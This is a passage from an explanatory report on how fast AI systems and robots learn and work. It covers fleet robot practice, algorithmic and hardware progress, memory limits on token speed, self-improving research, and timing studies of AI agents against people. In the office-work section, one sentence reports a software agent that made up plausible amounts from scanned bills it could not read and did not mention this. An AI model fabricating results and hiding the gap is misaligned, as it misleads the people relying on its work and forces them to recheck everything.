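The researchers then tested each model 120 times, on two robots that had not taken part in the training.

| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and putting away a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
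| Packing a phone and accessories in a box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Human corrections raised the average success rate from 36.3% to 81.0%, and the robots' own practice then raised it to 97.3%, eliminating 86% of the remaining failures. The trained models also beat six people who steered the robots by remote control and succeeded in only 75% of their attempts to pack the phone. That comparison is a poor measure of human dexterity, because the same people would probably have done much better with their own hands.

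The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30 on a single day, with an hour for lunch, and produced 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours. Thirty faults affected 22 of the robots but took up only 1.3% of the fleet's time, because the software restarted each failed robot separately while the others carried on.

Fleet size mattered a great deal. Every robot practised for the same length of time, so a smaller fleet had less experience to learn from. With 8 robots, the model for packing phones did worse after practice than before. With 16, it improved from 79.2% to 86.7%, a difference that could be chance in a test of this size. With 96, it reached 98.3%, an increase much too large to be chance.

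More experience doesn't automatically help. When Yu and colleagues trained the 16-robot model on randomly chosen successful attempts, without using failures to select them, its success rate fell to 64.2%, well below where it started. They also found that giving the robots the latest model every 500 training steps worked best. Updating every 100 steps lowered success to 75.0%, perhaps because the robots gathered too little experience with each version.

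### How much data does learning take?

People usually need far less data than machines to learn. Someone who read at 238 words per minute for 16 hours a day from birth to age 18 would take in about 1.5 billion words, or 2 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7,500 times as many. Since nobody reads that much, the true ratio is higher.

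A machine can still learn sooner if it processes data quickly enough. The time needed is

*T* = *D* / *r*,

where *D* is the amount of data required and *r* is the rate at which the learner takes it in. A machine that needs 7,500 times as much data finishes first if it takes in data more than 7,500 times as fast.

Machines can learn quickly from text. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as reading, so the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 48 billion operations per token, or 7.2 × 10²³ in total. A thousand processors that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second could finish the training in about 8 days at full capacity, or 25 days at a third of capacity. The person takes 18 years, though the comparison isn't exact because the person also learns to walk, cook and get along with others during that time.

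Simulation can work just as well when the simulated world is accurate. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from the results of its own games. A computer can reproduce the rules of chess exactly, so the program could play as fast as its processors allowed. Fabric, flexible stems and slightly misaligned screws are much harder to simulate, and a robot that practised with inaccurate versions of them might learn movements that fail on the real ones.

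Physical practice removes most of the machine's speed advantage. Packing the phone takes two to three minutes per attempt, and a faster processor can't shorten that time by much. The only way to gather experience much faster is to use more robots, which works only if they can make their attempts at the same time. One robot would have needed more than 27 days of continuous work to collect what 96 robots collected between morning and evening.

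Most adults could probably learn to pack a phone by hand after a few tries, compared with nearly 10,000 for the fleet, though Yu and colleagues didn't measure how quickly people learn the task. An adult brings decades of practice at handling objects, but the robots also started with some ability, succeeding almost four times in five. For a physical skill like this one, a person probably needs far less practice and also learns sooner.

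Copying a learned skill saves time when many robots need it. The two test robots performed well without having practised, so other robots of the same model probably could too. People each have to learn the skill themselves. If that took an hour per person, the fleet's 660 robot-hours would equal the total learning time of 660 people, and every further robot would acquire the skill in the time it takes to copy a file. This comparison leaves out the earlier human teaching.

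### Is the condition met?

Current robots meet part of the condition. They can learn skills from their own experience and retain them, and in Yu and colleagues' work, the robots produced all the new movements themselves. But people chose the tasks, designed and ran the training, judged every attempt and put the objects back afterwards. Their judgments conveyed very little information, since a verdict of success or failure is at most one bit, and the operators supplied fewer than 10,000 bits in the whole 96-robot run. A system that could recognize its own failures might replace the operators as judges. Resetting the scene may be harder to automate, because a failed attempt can leave the objects anywhere.

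These experiments also provide little evidence about whether robots keep their older skills. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so a model that got better at packing phones did not have to retain the ability to fold a T-shirt. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence because they used one model for all eight tasks, but the robots practised those tasks together. A robot in ordinary use would meet new tasks one after another, which is when forgetting is most likely.

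Language models can keep new facts in files, and methods such as Hossen and colleagues' reduce the damage from changing how a model behaves. With these methods, people generally still decide what the model should study. *TFGN* treats this as an open problem separate from forgetting, since even a network that never forgot anything would still need to decide when and what to learn. Dupoux and colleagues' complaint that AI systems outsource their learning to experts therefore still applies to most AI systems.

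Researchers disagree about whether better versions of current methods will be enough to reach human-level general intelligence. According to Genewein and colleagues, there is fairly broad agreement that today's approach, in which developers train a large network and then freeze it, won't be. They list continual learning among the missing capabilities but regard it as an extension of current methods. They consider a more radical change, such as a new kind of network or training procedure, likely only if these extensions stop producing progress.

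The theoretical case for current methods starts from an ideal learner that considers every hypothesis a computer could represent, favours simple ones and revises its beliefs with each observation. No real machine can run it, but a network trained to predict many kinds of data should come to behave somewhat like it, because predicting well requires adjusting to the data so far. Such a network could in principle learn something new from its context, without changing its parameters. Genewein and colleagues find no fundamental theoretical obstacle to taking this approach a long way, though they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive. For robots, one practical obstacle is that a context of a million tokens holds less than a minute of full video.

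The fleet experiments suggest that current methods can be extended, at least for physical skills. Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both added a way to learn from practice to existing types of vision-language-action model, without needing a new kind of network. The evidence is weaker for learning that accumulates over years, because one experiment lasted four hours and the other's largest run lasted a day. A harder test would put a robot in an unfamiliar workplace for several months, with nobody judging its attempts or tidying up after it, and then measure what it had learned and forgotten.

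## How much do better algorithms and better hardware contribute?

Faster processors and better algorithms both speed up a robot's training, reading and reasoning, though a faster processor can't do much to shorten its physical practice. Forecasters often combine these gains in one measure, effective compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) pointed out that the gains multiply. For example, a chip that is twice as fast, running an algorithm that needs half as many operations, finishes in a quarter of the time.

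Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute in AI grows about tenfold every year. They multiply the yearly growth in computing power per dollar, in spending on hardware and in algorithmic efficiency:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

and round down to 10 to be conservative. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

More spending buys more machines but doesn't improve each one, so a robot with a fixed price gains only from better hardware and algorithms. Together, these improve by a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year. Genewein and colleagues use a factor of 4 as an illustration. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and $1,000 in ten.

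Spending also can't keep growing this fast for long. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that the five largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in data centres in 2025. Ten years of growth at 2.5 times a year would raise that to nearly $4,000 trillion, more than 30 times what the world produces in a year. But spending had not slowed by 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

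### How fast do algorithms improve?

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure because developers usually adopt new algorithms and bigger computers at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They first put 179 models on a single scale of ability, *C*, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

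where *F* is the computation used in training, *k* is how much ability rises with computation, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*).

To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation used one training recipe, so the differences in ability within it should come from computation. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the yearly gain was a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6. This estimate is very uncertain, since the Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20. The full range runs from 1 to 50, and the factor of 3 that Genewein and colleagues use is well within that range.

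*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives a much higher estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year. It covers "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an ability that some model already has falls. Catch-up progress could be faster than progress at the frontier because latecomers know what is possible and can learn from the leaders' models.

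Some of the gain from better algorithms also depends on having a lot of computing power. Researchers had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed key innovations from small models to see how much each had contributed. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold. Further experiments suggest that much of the rest appears only at large scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that, in an extreme case, new algorithms would eventually stop helping if companies stopped buying more computing power.

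The price of running models is another measure of progress. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the models that offered the best value. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, since competition leaves little room for profit on these, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. This left a factor of about 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 3.22 for the same quantity, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

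Most of these estimates therefore support a gain of at least a few-fold per year, but they come mainly from tests of reasoning and general ability. Li's test of obscure knowledge showed that the number of facts a model stores for its size has hardly risen.

### Bigger, more numerous or faster

Suppose a company's computers run 100 copies of a model, each writing 100 tokens per second. If the system becomes ten times more efficient, the company could run 1,000 copies at the same speed. It could instead run 100 copies of a model that does ten times as much computation per token, or run the original 100 copies at up to 1,000 tokens per second each. It could also divide the gain, for example by running five times as many copies at twice the speed, but it can't have all three benefits in full.

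Developers have used much of the gain to build bigger models that reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the price of a fixed level of performance fell. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with spending more on each answer.

More efficient training also makes the finished model faster, but by less than the gain in training efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues note that the number of parameters is roughly proportional to the square root of the computation used in training. If training became ten times more efficient and this relationship held, a model with the same ability would be about √10 ≈ 3.2 times smaller. Developers can get the same ability from an even smaller model by training it for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability*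 cites an estimate that making a model ten times cheaper to run this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training.

### Why memory limits serial speed

To write each new token, a chip has to read all the model's active parameters, the ones it uses for that token, from memory. If they take up *S* bytes and the memory delivers *B* bytes per second, each token takes at least

*t* = *S*/*B*.

Suppose a model has 25 billion active parameters of 16 bits each, which take up 50 gigabytes (GB). A chip that reads 8 terabytes (TB) per second from memory, about the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, needs 50 GB ÷ 8 TB/s = 6.25 milliseconds to read them for each token. It can therefore write at most 160 tokens per second, about 60 times as fast as the expert typist.

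Each time the chip reads the parameters, it can use them for many users at once. With 100 users, it might produce 16,000 tokens per second in total, but each user would still receive at most 160. Throughput can therefore grow much faster than serial speed. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models the resulting trade-off between the cost of a token and how quickly one copy can write.

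A long context, which serves as a model's working memory, slows the model down further. The system stores intermediate results for every earlier token and rereads them at each step, so the minimum time becomes (*S* + *K*)/*B*, where *K* is the size of those results. Patel and Singh calculate that 128,000 tokens of context would take up 17.2 GB in Llama 3 8B, which has 16 GB of parameters, so each token would take about twice as long. In the smallest Llama 2 model, which stores these results less efficiently, each token would take about six times as long.

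A "mixture of experts" model can store more knowledge with less loss of speed because each token passes through only some parts of the network. Mixtral has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion per token, so at 16 bits per parameter it holds 93 GB and reads only 26 GB at each step. All 93 GB still have to be ready in memory because the next token may need a different part.

Real machines often fall short of the limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models that served one user at a time, much as a robot would run its own model. Nvidia's small L4 chip reached about 81% of its memory's rated speed, but the much faster H100 reached only 27%. The H100's memory was rated 11 times as fast as the L4's but delivered data only about 3.7 times as fast. At 27%, the model in the example would write 43 tokens per second.

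Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that Nvidia's chips became 80 times faster at arithmetic between 2012 and 2022 (about 55% a year), while their memory became only 17 times faster (about 33% a year). By their figures, the eight memory stacks in Nvidia's new Rubin chip could deliver about 16 TB per second, which would raise the limit in the example to roughly 330 tokens per second. But at 33% a year, one copy of a fixed model doubles in speed only every two and a half years, far slower than the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute.

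### Ways to write faster

Engineers can reduce how much data each chip has to read, or get more tokens from each read. The table shows what several methods could do for the 50 GB model.

| Method | Minimum time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Original model on one chip | 6.25 ms | 160 |
| Distillation to half the size | 3.13 ms | 320 |
| Speculative decoding, if 3 times faster | 2.08 ms | 480 |
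| Splitting across 8 chips, with 1.2 ms of communication | 1.98 ms | 505 |
| Quantization from 16 to 4 bits | 1.56 ms | 640 |

Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. Patel and Singh report that some methods reduce parameters to 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy. There may not be much room to go lower. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, and a model filled to that capacity cannot be compressed below it without losing information.

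Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's reasoning ability but can store fewer facts.

In speculative decoding, a quick method drafts several tokens and the full model checks them all at once. The full model keeps those before the first one it rejects, so reading the parameters once may produce several tokens. *Sequential Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that this makes DeepSeek-V3 up to three times faster. The gain is smaller when the text is hard to predict, because the full model rejects more of the draft.

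Splitting a model across chips lets each one read a different part at the same time, but the chips must keep exchanging results. At the table's assumed 120 exchanges per token and 10 microseconds per exchange, the model would stay below 833 tokens per second even with unlimited chips. Quantizing the split model to 4 bits would raise its speed only from 505 to about 717 tokens per second, because communication would then take most of the time. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of hardware limits, found a similar ceiling. On systems with the type of memory used in Blackwell chips, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama levels off at about 750 tokens per second per user.

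Another approach puts the memory on the processor itself. Cerebras makes a chip from an entire silicon wafer and spreads the model's parameters across it, which avoids fetching them from external memory, as *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains. But Ma and Patterson say that language models soon became too large for on-chip memory, so Cerebras and its competitor Groq had to add external memory.

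*Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) identifies writing one token at a time as a bottleneck. Diffusion models avoid it by producing a rough version of the whole output at once, then improving it over several rounds. Ma and Patterson say this mainly requires more arithmetic, which chipmakers can supply more easily than faster memory.

### Memory and power in a robot

Many robots can't carry the kind of memory that data centres use. Ma and Patterson list a low-power module that holds 16 GB, delivers 51 GB per second and uses 3 watts. Four of these could hold the 50 GB model and deliver 204 GB per second, so the robot would write about 4 tokens per second, not much faster than the expert typist's 2.6. Quantizing the model to 4 bits would raise this to about 16. A robot can also write faster by carrying a smaller model or connecting to a data centre.

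Fast memory also uses a lot of power. According to Ma and Patterson, a stack of the newest type delivers about 41 GB per second for each watt. At that efficiency, reading 8 TB per second takes about 195 watts, nearly ten times what a human brain uses, not counting the power the processor uses for arithmetic.

Limited supplies of memory and electricity could also hold back growth. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency, which expects a shortage of fast memory to last until at least the end of 2027. The agency also projects that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Ma and Patterson write that the price of fast memory per gigabyte rose about 35% between 2023 and 2025.

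One proposal is to build similar stacks from flash memory, which could hold ten times as much. Frequent rewriting wears flash out, so it would suit a model with fixed parameters better than a robot that changes its parameters as it learns.

### The speed explosion

If machines could do the work of computer engineers, their own speed might determine how quickly they got faster. Ray Solomonoff described this kind of runaway growth in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and David Chalmers later made similar arguments. A simple version goes as follows:

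1. Human engineers take two years to double the speed of computers.
2. Machines that think as fast as these engineers take over the work and achieve the next doubling in two years.
3. They now run twice as fast, so the same amount of work takes them one year.
4. The doubling after that takes half a year, and so on.

The total time is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

After *t* years, the machines run 4/(4 − *t*) times as fast as they did at the start. They are 8 times as fast after three and a half years, and the formula reaches infinity after four. No real machine can be infinitely fast, so at least one of the assumptions must fail before then.

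The argument assumes that all the work speeds up, which is doubtful. Suppose factories and experiments take up half of the original two years and continue at their ordinary pace. The doublings then take 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 years and so on, but never less than one. Ten doublings take about 12 years, compared with just under 4 in the original argument and 20 with human engineers. If a machine thought a thousand times faster than a person, it could do about 167 years of human thinking while waiting two months for a new chip.

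Growth could still be very fast if the slow steps took only a tenth of the original two years. The machines would eventually approach five doublings a year, or a 32-fold increase.

The argument also depends on each doubling taking the same amount of thinking. If each one took twice as much as the last, the machines' extra speed would only offset the extra thinking, and every doubling would take two years. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that semiconductors and other traditional industries have needed ever more research to keep improving at a steady rate. The machines' thinking must also speed up as much as their processors do, which won't happen if memory doesn't keep up.

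### Can AI speed up AI research?

Better algorithms don't require new factories, so an explosion might be more likely in software. Cunningham and colleagues analyse whether AI progress could become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. In their main calculation, this happens if

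(return on research) × (effect of ability on research) × (effect of algorithms on ability) > 1.

They set the return on research at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues, and estimate the effect of algorithms on this index at 6.5. The effect of ability on research must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

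The available evidence points to a smaller effect. Anthropic's engineers reported that its AI system Claude made them four times as productive. Over the period in which this gain arose, Claude had improved by 16 points on the index, so each point was worth

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, which would make the true figure lower still. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining. They call the calculation very rough, however, and they expect the effect to grow as models improve.

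Other figures from 2026 show that AI is helping with research. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared decisions about how to proceed with AI research, Claude Mythos Preview's beat people's 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that at OpenAI, contributors to the coding tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

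These figures measure how much AI helps people who still direct the work, so they aren't evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration. More code also doesn't necessarily mean better algorithms. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

Experiments could also slow automated research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A machine researcher that thought instantly would still have to wait for experiments to finish. It might also become very good at problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while its other abilities improved more slowly.

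### Moravec's forecasts

In the 1990s, Hans Moravec tried to forecast robot intelligence from computing power. In his 1998 essay *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, he estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, he calculated that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s. Around the same time, he predicted robots with roughly the intelligence of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040.

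Hardware reached the level Moravec predicted roughly on time. A graphics card that cost one or two thousand dollars in the mid-2020s could perform on the order of 10¹⁴ simple operations per second. The match is only approximate, because each of these operations does less than the instructions Moravec had in mind, and other estimates of the brain's computing power are higher.

Robots developed more slowly than Moravec predicted, and in 2020 none could learn and get around as flexibly as a mouse. Language models could also write essays and computer programs before robots could reliably handle everyday objects. Moravec knew that perception and movement would be difficult, but he expected them to come first once computers were powerful enough. Robots also needed suitable training methods and a lot of experience, as the nearly 10,000 attempts at packing a phone show.

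Computing power still mattered a great deal. Today's networks would have been impossible to train on the computers of 1998, and work by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggests that many better algorithms help only on large machines. Moravec's method predicted reasonably well when powerful hardware would become affordable, but it was poor at predicting what robots could do with it.

### Physical limits

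Physics allows much faster machines. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. If the chips running a model were 3 metres apart, a signal and its reply would take at least 20 nanoseconds. With 120 such exchanges per token, the speed of light would allow about 400,000 tokens per second. The limit of 833 tokens per second in the earlier example comes from delays in electronics and networks.

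Erasing information also requires a minimum amount of energy, which the physicist Rolf Landauer (not the Landauer who estimated human memory) identified in 1961. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The 50 GB model performs about 50 billion operations per token. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the minimum would be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ joules per token. Just reading the parameters from the newest memory takes about 1.2 joules, more than eight million times as much. In principle, a computer could use even less energy than Landauer's minimum by not erasing information, but nobody has built a practical machine that works this way.

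Storage is also far from its physical limits. A kilogram of silicon contains about 2 × 10²⁵ atoms. If engineers could store one bit per million atoms, that kilogram would hold 2 × 10¹⁹ bits, more than 40,000 times the estimated 470 trillion bits in the brain's synapses.

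## Does faster computation finish a task sooner, on a computer or in a robot?

Even a computer at the limits of physics would save little time on a task that consists mostly of waiting or moving things. Suppose a task takes time *T*, and thinking takes up a share *p* of it. Everything else, such as waiting for a program to open or moving an arm, takes (1 − *p*)*T*. If the thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole task takes

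(1 − *p*)*T* + *pT*/*s*.

Dividing the old time by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Sotala's formula for extra processors is the same law, with the number of processors in place of *s*.

A one-hour task that is 80% thinking has 48 minutes of thinking and 12 minutes of other work. If the thinking becomes 50 times faster, it takes just under a minute, so the whole task takes about 13 minutes and is 4.6 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would save only about one more minute, for a speed-up of 5, while halving the time for the other work would save six minutes.

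The law assumes that speeding up one part doesn't change how long the other parts take. But fast work may need extra checking, which adds time, and better thinking may make some of the slow steps unnecessary.

### Office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compared AI models with experienced professionals from 44 occupations. The professionals estimated that the 220 tasks in the main comparison took them an average of 404 minutes each. Other professionals judged the results without being told which came from a model, although they may have recognized some by their style.

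GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professionals, at about four and a half minutes per task, and the judges preferred its work in 39% of comparisons. But someone who uses the model has to read what it produces, which took 109 minutes on average, and redo the job if the result isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the professional's time and *w* the share of comparisons the model wins, the expected total is

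*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H* = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

This is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. The same calculation for older models shows that raw speed was a poor predictor of the time saved.

| Model | Raw speed-up | Win rate | Speed-up after review and rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 327 | 12.5% | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 186 | 29.1% | 1.02 |
| o3 | 161 | 35.2% | 1.08 |
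| GPT-5 | 90 | 39.0% | 1.12 |

GPT-4o was the fastest model, but using it made the work slower. If GPT-5 had answered instantly, its speed-up would have risen only from 1.12 to 1.14 times. With an 80% win rate and no change in speed, it would have made the work about 2.1 times faster. Even a model that always won would make the work at most 3.7 times faster, because the review would still take 109 minutes.

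The calculation underrates the models in two ways. It treats every losing result as worthless, although judges who looked again at GPT-5's failures most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human version. It also leaves out the time someone would normally spend checking a professional's work. But it ignores the damage from catastrophic failures, which the judges put at about 3% of GPT-5's failures. The tasks also came with complete instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut these to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it had to work out what the job required.

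In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) measured working times instead of asking for estimates. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design, and recorded their screens. Four software agents attempted the same tasks. Where both a person and an agent succeeded, the agent took 88.3% less time, making it about 8.5 times faster.

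But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, so this comparison covers only the tasks that suited them. They wrote programs for almost everything, even visual design, which helps explain both their speed and their mistakes. One agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Anyone using that spreadsheet would have to check every figure against the bills, which is most of the original job.

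Some of the freelancers used AI themselves. Those who used it for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't, while those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower because they had to check and debug the results. The evidence for the slowdown is weak, since it comes from only about three recordings. Dividing the work between a person and an agent can save a lot of time. In one data analysis task, an agent had failed because it couldn't find its way through the folders. When a person fetched the files and left the analysis to the agent, the job took 68.7% less time than it took the person alone.

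### Using ordinary programs

Software agents can also operate programs made for people. The agent looks at a screenshot, decides what to do, clicks or types, and looks again. In 2025, this was slow. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job that should take a beginner under 30 seconds.

Faster computing would have helped a great deal here. In GTA1, one of the agents timed, planning and judging the next step took 97% of the time, while screenshots, clicks and typing took about 1%. By Amdahl's law, instant planning and judging would have made it about 35 times faster. If the same shares held for the double-spacing job, it would have taken about 21 seconds. The leading agents also took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, and later steps could take three times as long as early ones because the model had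 to reread everything that had happened so far.

Agents improved quickly in 2026. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested models from many companies on identical virtual computers, using 50 tasks from OSWorld, a set of short jobs in ordinary desktop programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its lowest reasoning setting, scored 90.8% and took an average of 89.5 seconds per task. *OS-Omni* (2026) cites a success rate of 72.4% and a median time of about 112 seconds for people on OSWorld.

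People finish very small computer tasks faster than AI agents do, but agents can finish long ones faster. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,910 tasks that each involved a single control, such as a date picker or a slider. A person took 4.8 seconds per task on average, and the fastest agent took 3.7 times as long. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested longer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim with evidence from emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, while GPT-6 Astra averaged about 15 minutes.

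| Kind of task | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Using one control | 4.8 seconds (mean) | at least 3.7 times as long |
| Short desktop job | 112 seconds (median), 72.4% success | 89.5 seconds (mean), 90.8% score |
| Long workflow | 1.6 hours (median) | 15 minutes (mean), 75.0% score |

One explanation is that agents take each action slowly but can do a lot in one action. GPT-6 Astra needed about 19 actions for a short desktop job, or 4.7 seconds per action, while the person in the tests of Guan and colleagues took about 1.8 seconds per step. But an agent can type a whole page in one action. It also reads much faster than a person, which matters more in a long job with many documents. The pattern is also partly due to the age of the models, because Guan and colleagues tested models older than GPT-6 Astra.

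These comparisons are rough because the human and agent figures cover different selections of tasks and mix medians with means. The results also depend on which people the agents are compared with. *OSExpert* (2026) compared agents with experts who knew the programs well, and the agents took 5 to 50 times as long. The experts averaged 11 to 48 seconds, depending on the group of tasks. OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview, an older model, averaged 240 to 361 seconds and almost never succeeded.

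The score for long workflows also includes partial credit for unfinished work. In tests published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit on *OSWorld 2.0* but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra's 75.0% may also include many incomplete tasks. The 15 minutes doesn't include the time a person would need to find and finish the missing parts.

### When a faster part slows the whole

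Aggarwal and colleagues found that speeding up one part of an agent's work could make the whole task slower. A standard set-up takes two to three seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot. They built one that takes milliseconds, which cut the computer's share of each task from 12.7 seconds to 0.3. GPT-6 Astra's average time per task still rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0, when the faster set-up alone would have cut it to about 77.

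The new system often took its screenshot before the program had responded. In one case, the agent opened the "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and asked for another screenshot 5.8 seconds later. The old delay had given programs time to react. An agent trained on the faster system might learn to wait a tenth of a second, so this problem looks fixable.

More thinking can also make a task faster. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium, the model wrote about two and a half times as many tokens per task, but its average time fell from 492 seconds to 268 and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. At the low setting, it had kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations. At medium, it avoided enough wasted steps to finish sooner despite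 the extra thinking. With the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, the same change doubled the time on short tasks without improving the score.

Agents can also save time by checking the screen less often. GPT-6 Astra normally sends several actions at once and checks the screen afterwards. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited it to one action at a time, its score stayed at 91.6% but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Agents can't avoid some delays, because programs take time to start and respond. *OS-Omni* found that people needed about half as many steps on Android as on a Mac, yet took longer.

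### From written code to released software

AI models write code very quickly, so software companies offer a good test of what happens when one stage of production speeds up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

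MIT Sloan reports that the 180% increase in coding activity led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. People have limited time for apps, so faster programming can't raise total use by much on its own.

Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see how strict this is, take the standard economic formula with that elasticity and suppose that AI effort *A* and human effort *H* matter equally:

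output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

AI effort and human effort both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI effort grows without limit while human effort stays at 1, output rises to 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Amdahl's law would allow output to double if AI sped up half the work. The equal weights are only illustrative, but they show how an enormous increase in code can produce a modest increase in finished software.

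Code can pile up at review, where another programmer reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that told its developers to double their output. The number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, and AI came to write about 90% of them. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review.

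The company kept up by relying less on human reviewers and more on AI, not by reviewing faster. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes written by AI took 22% longer to get from proposal to acceptance than other changes, after allowing for their size and author, but the company still produced much more code overall. Whether quality suffered matters a great deal, because faults that a reviewer would have caught take time to fix later.

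Genewein and colleagues expect this kind of bottleneck to be common. If AI makes most mental work cheap, the tasks that still need people would slow down the rest, which would increase the pressure to automate those tasks too. A fast automated reviewer would remove the delay if people could trust it, but an unreliable one would shift the delay to whoever fixes the faults.

### From camera to motor

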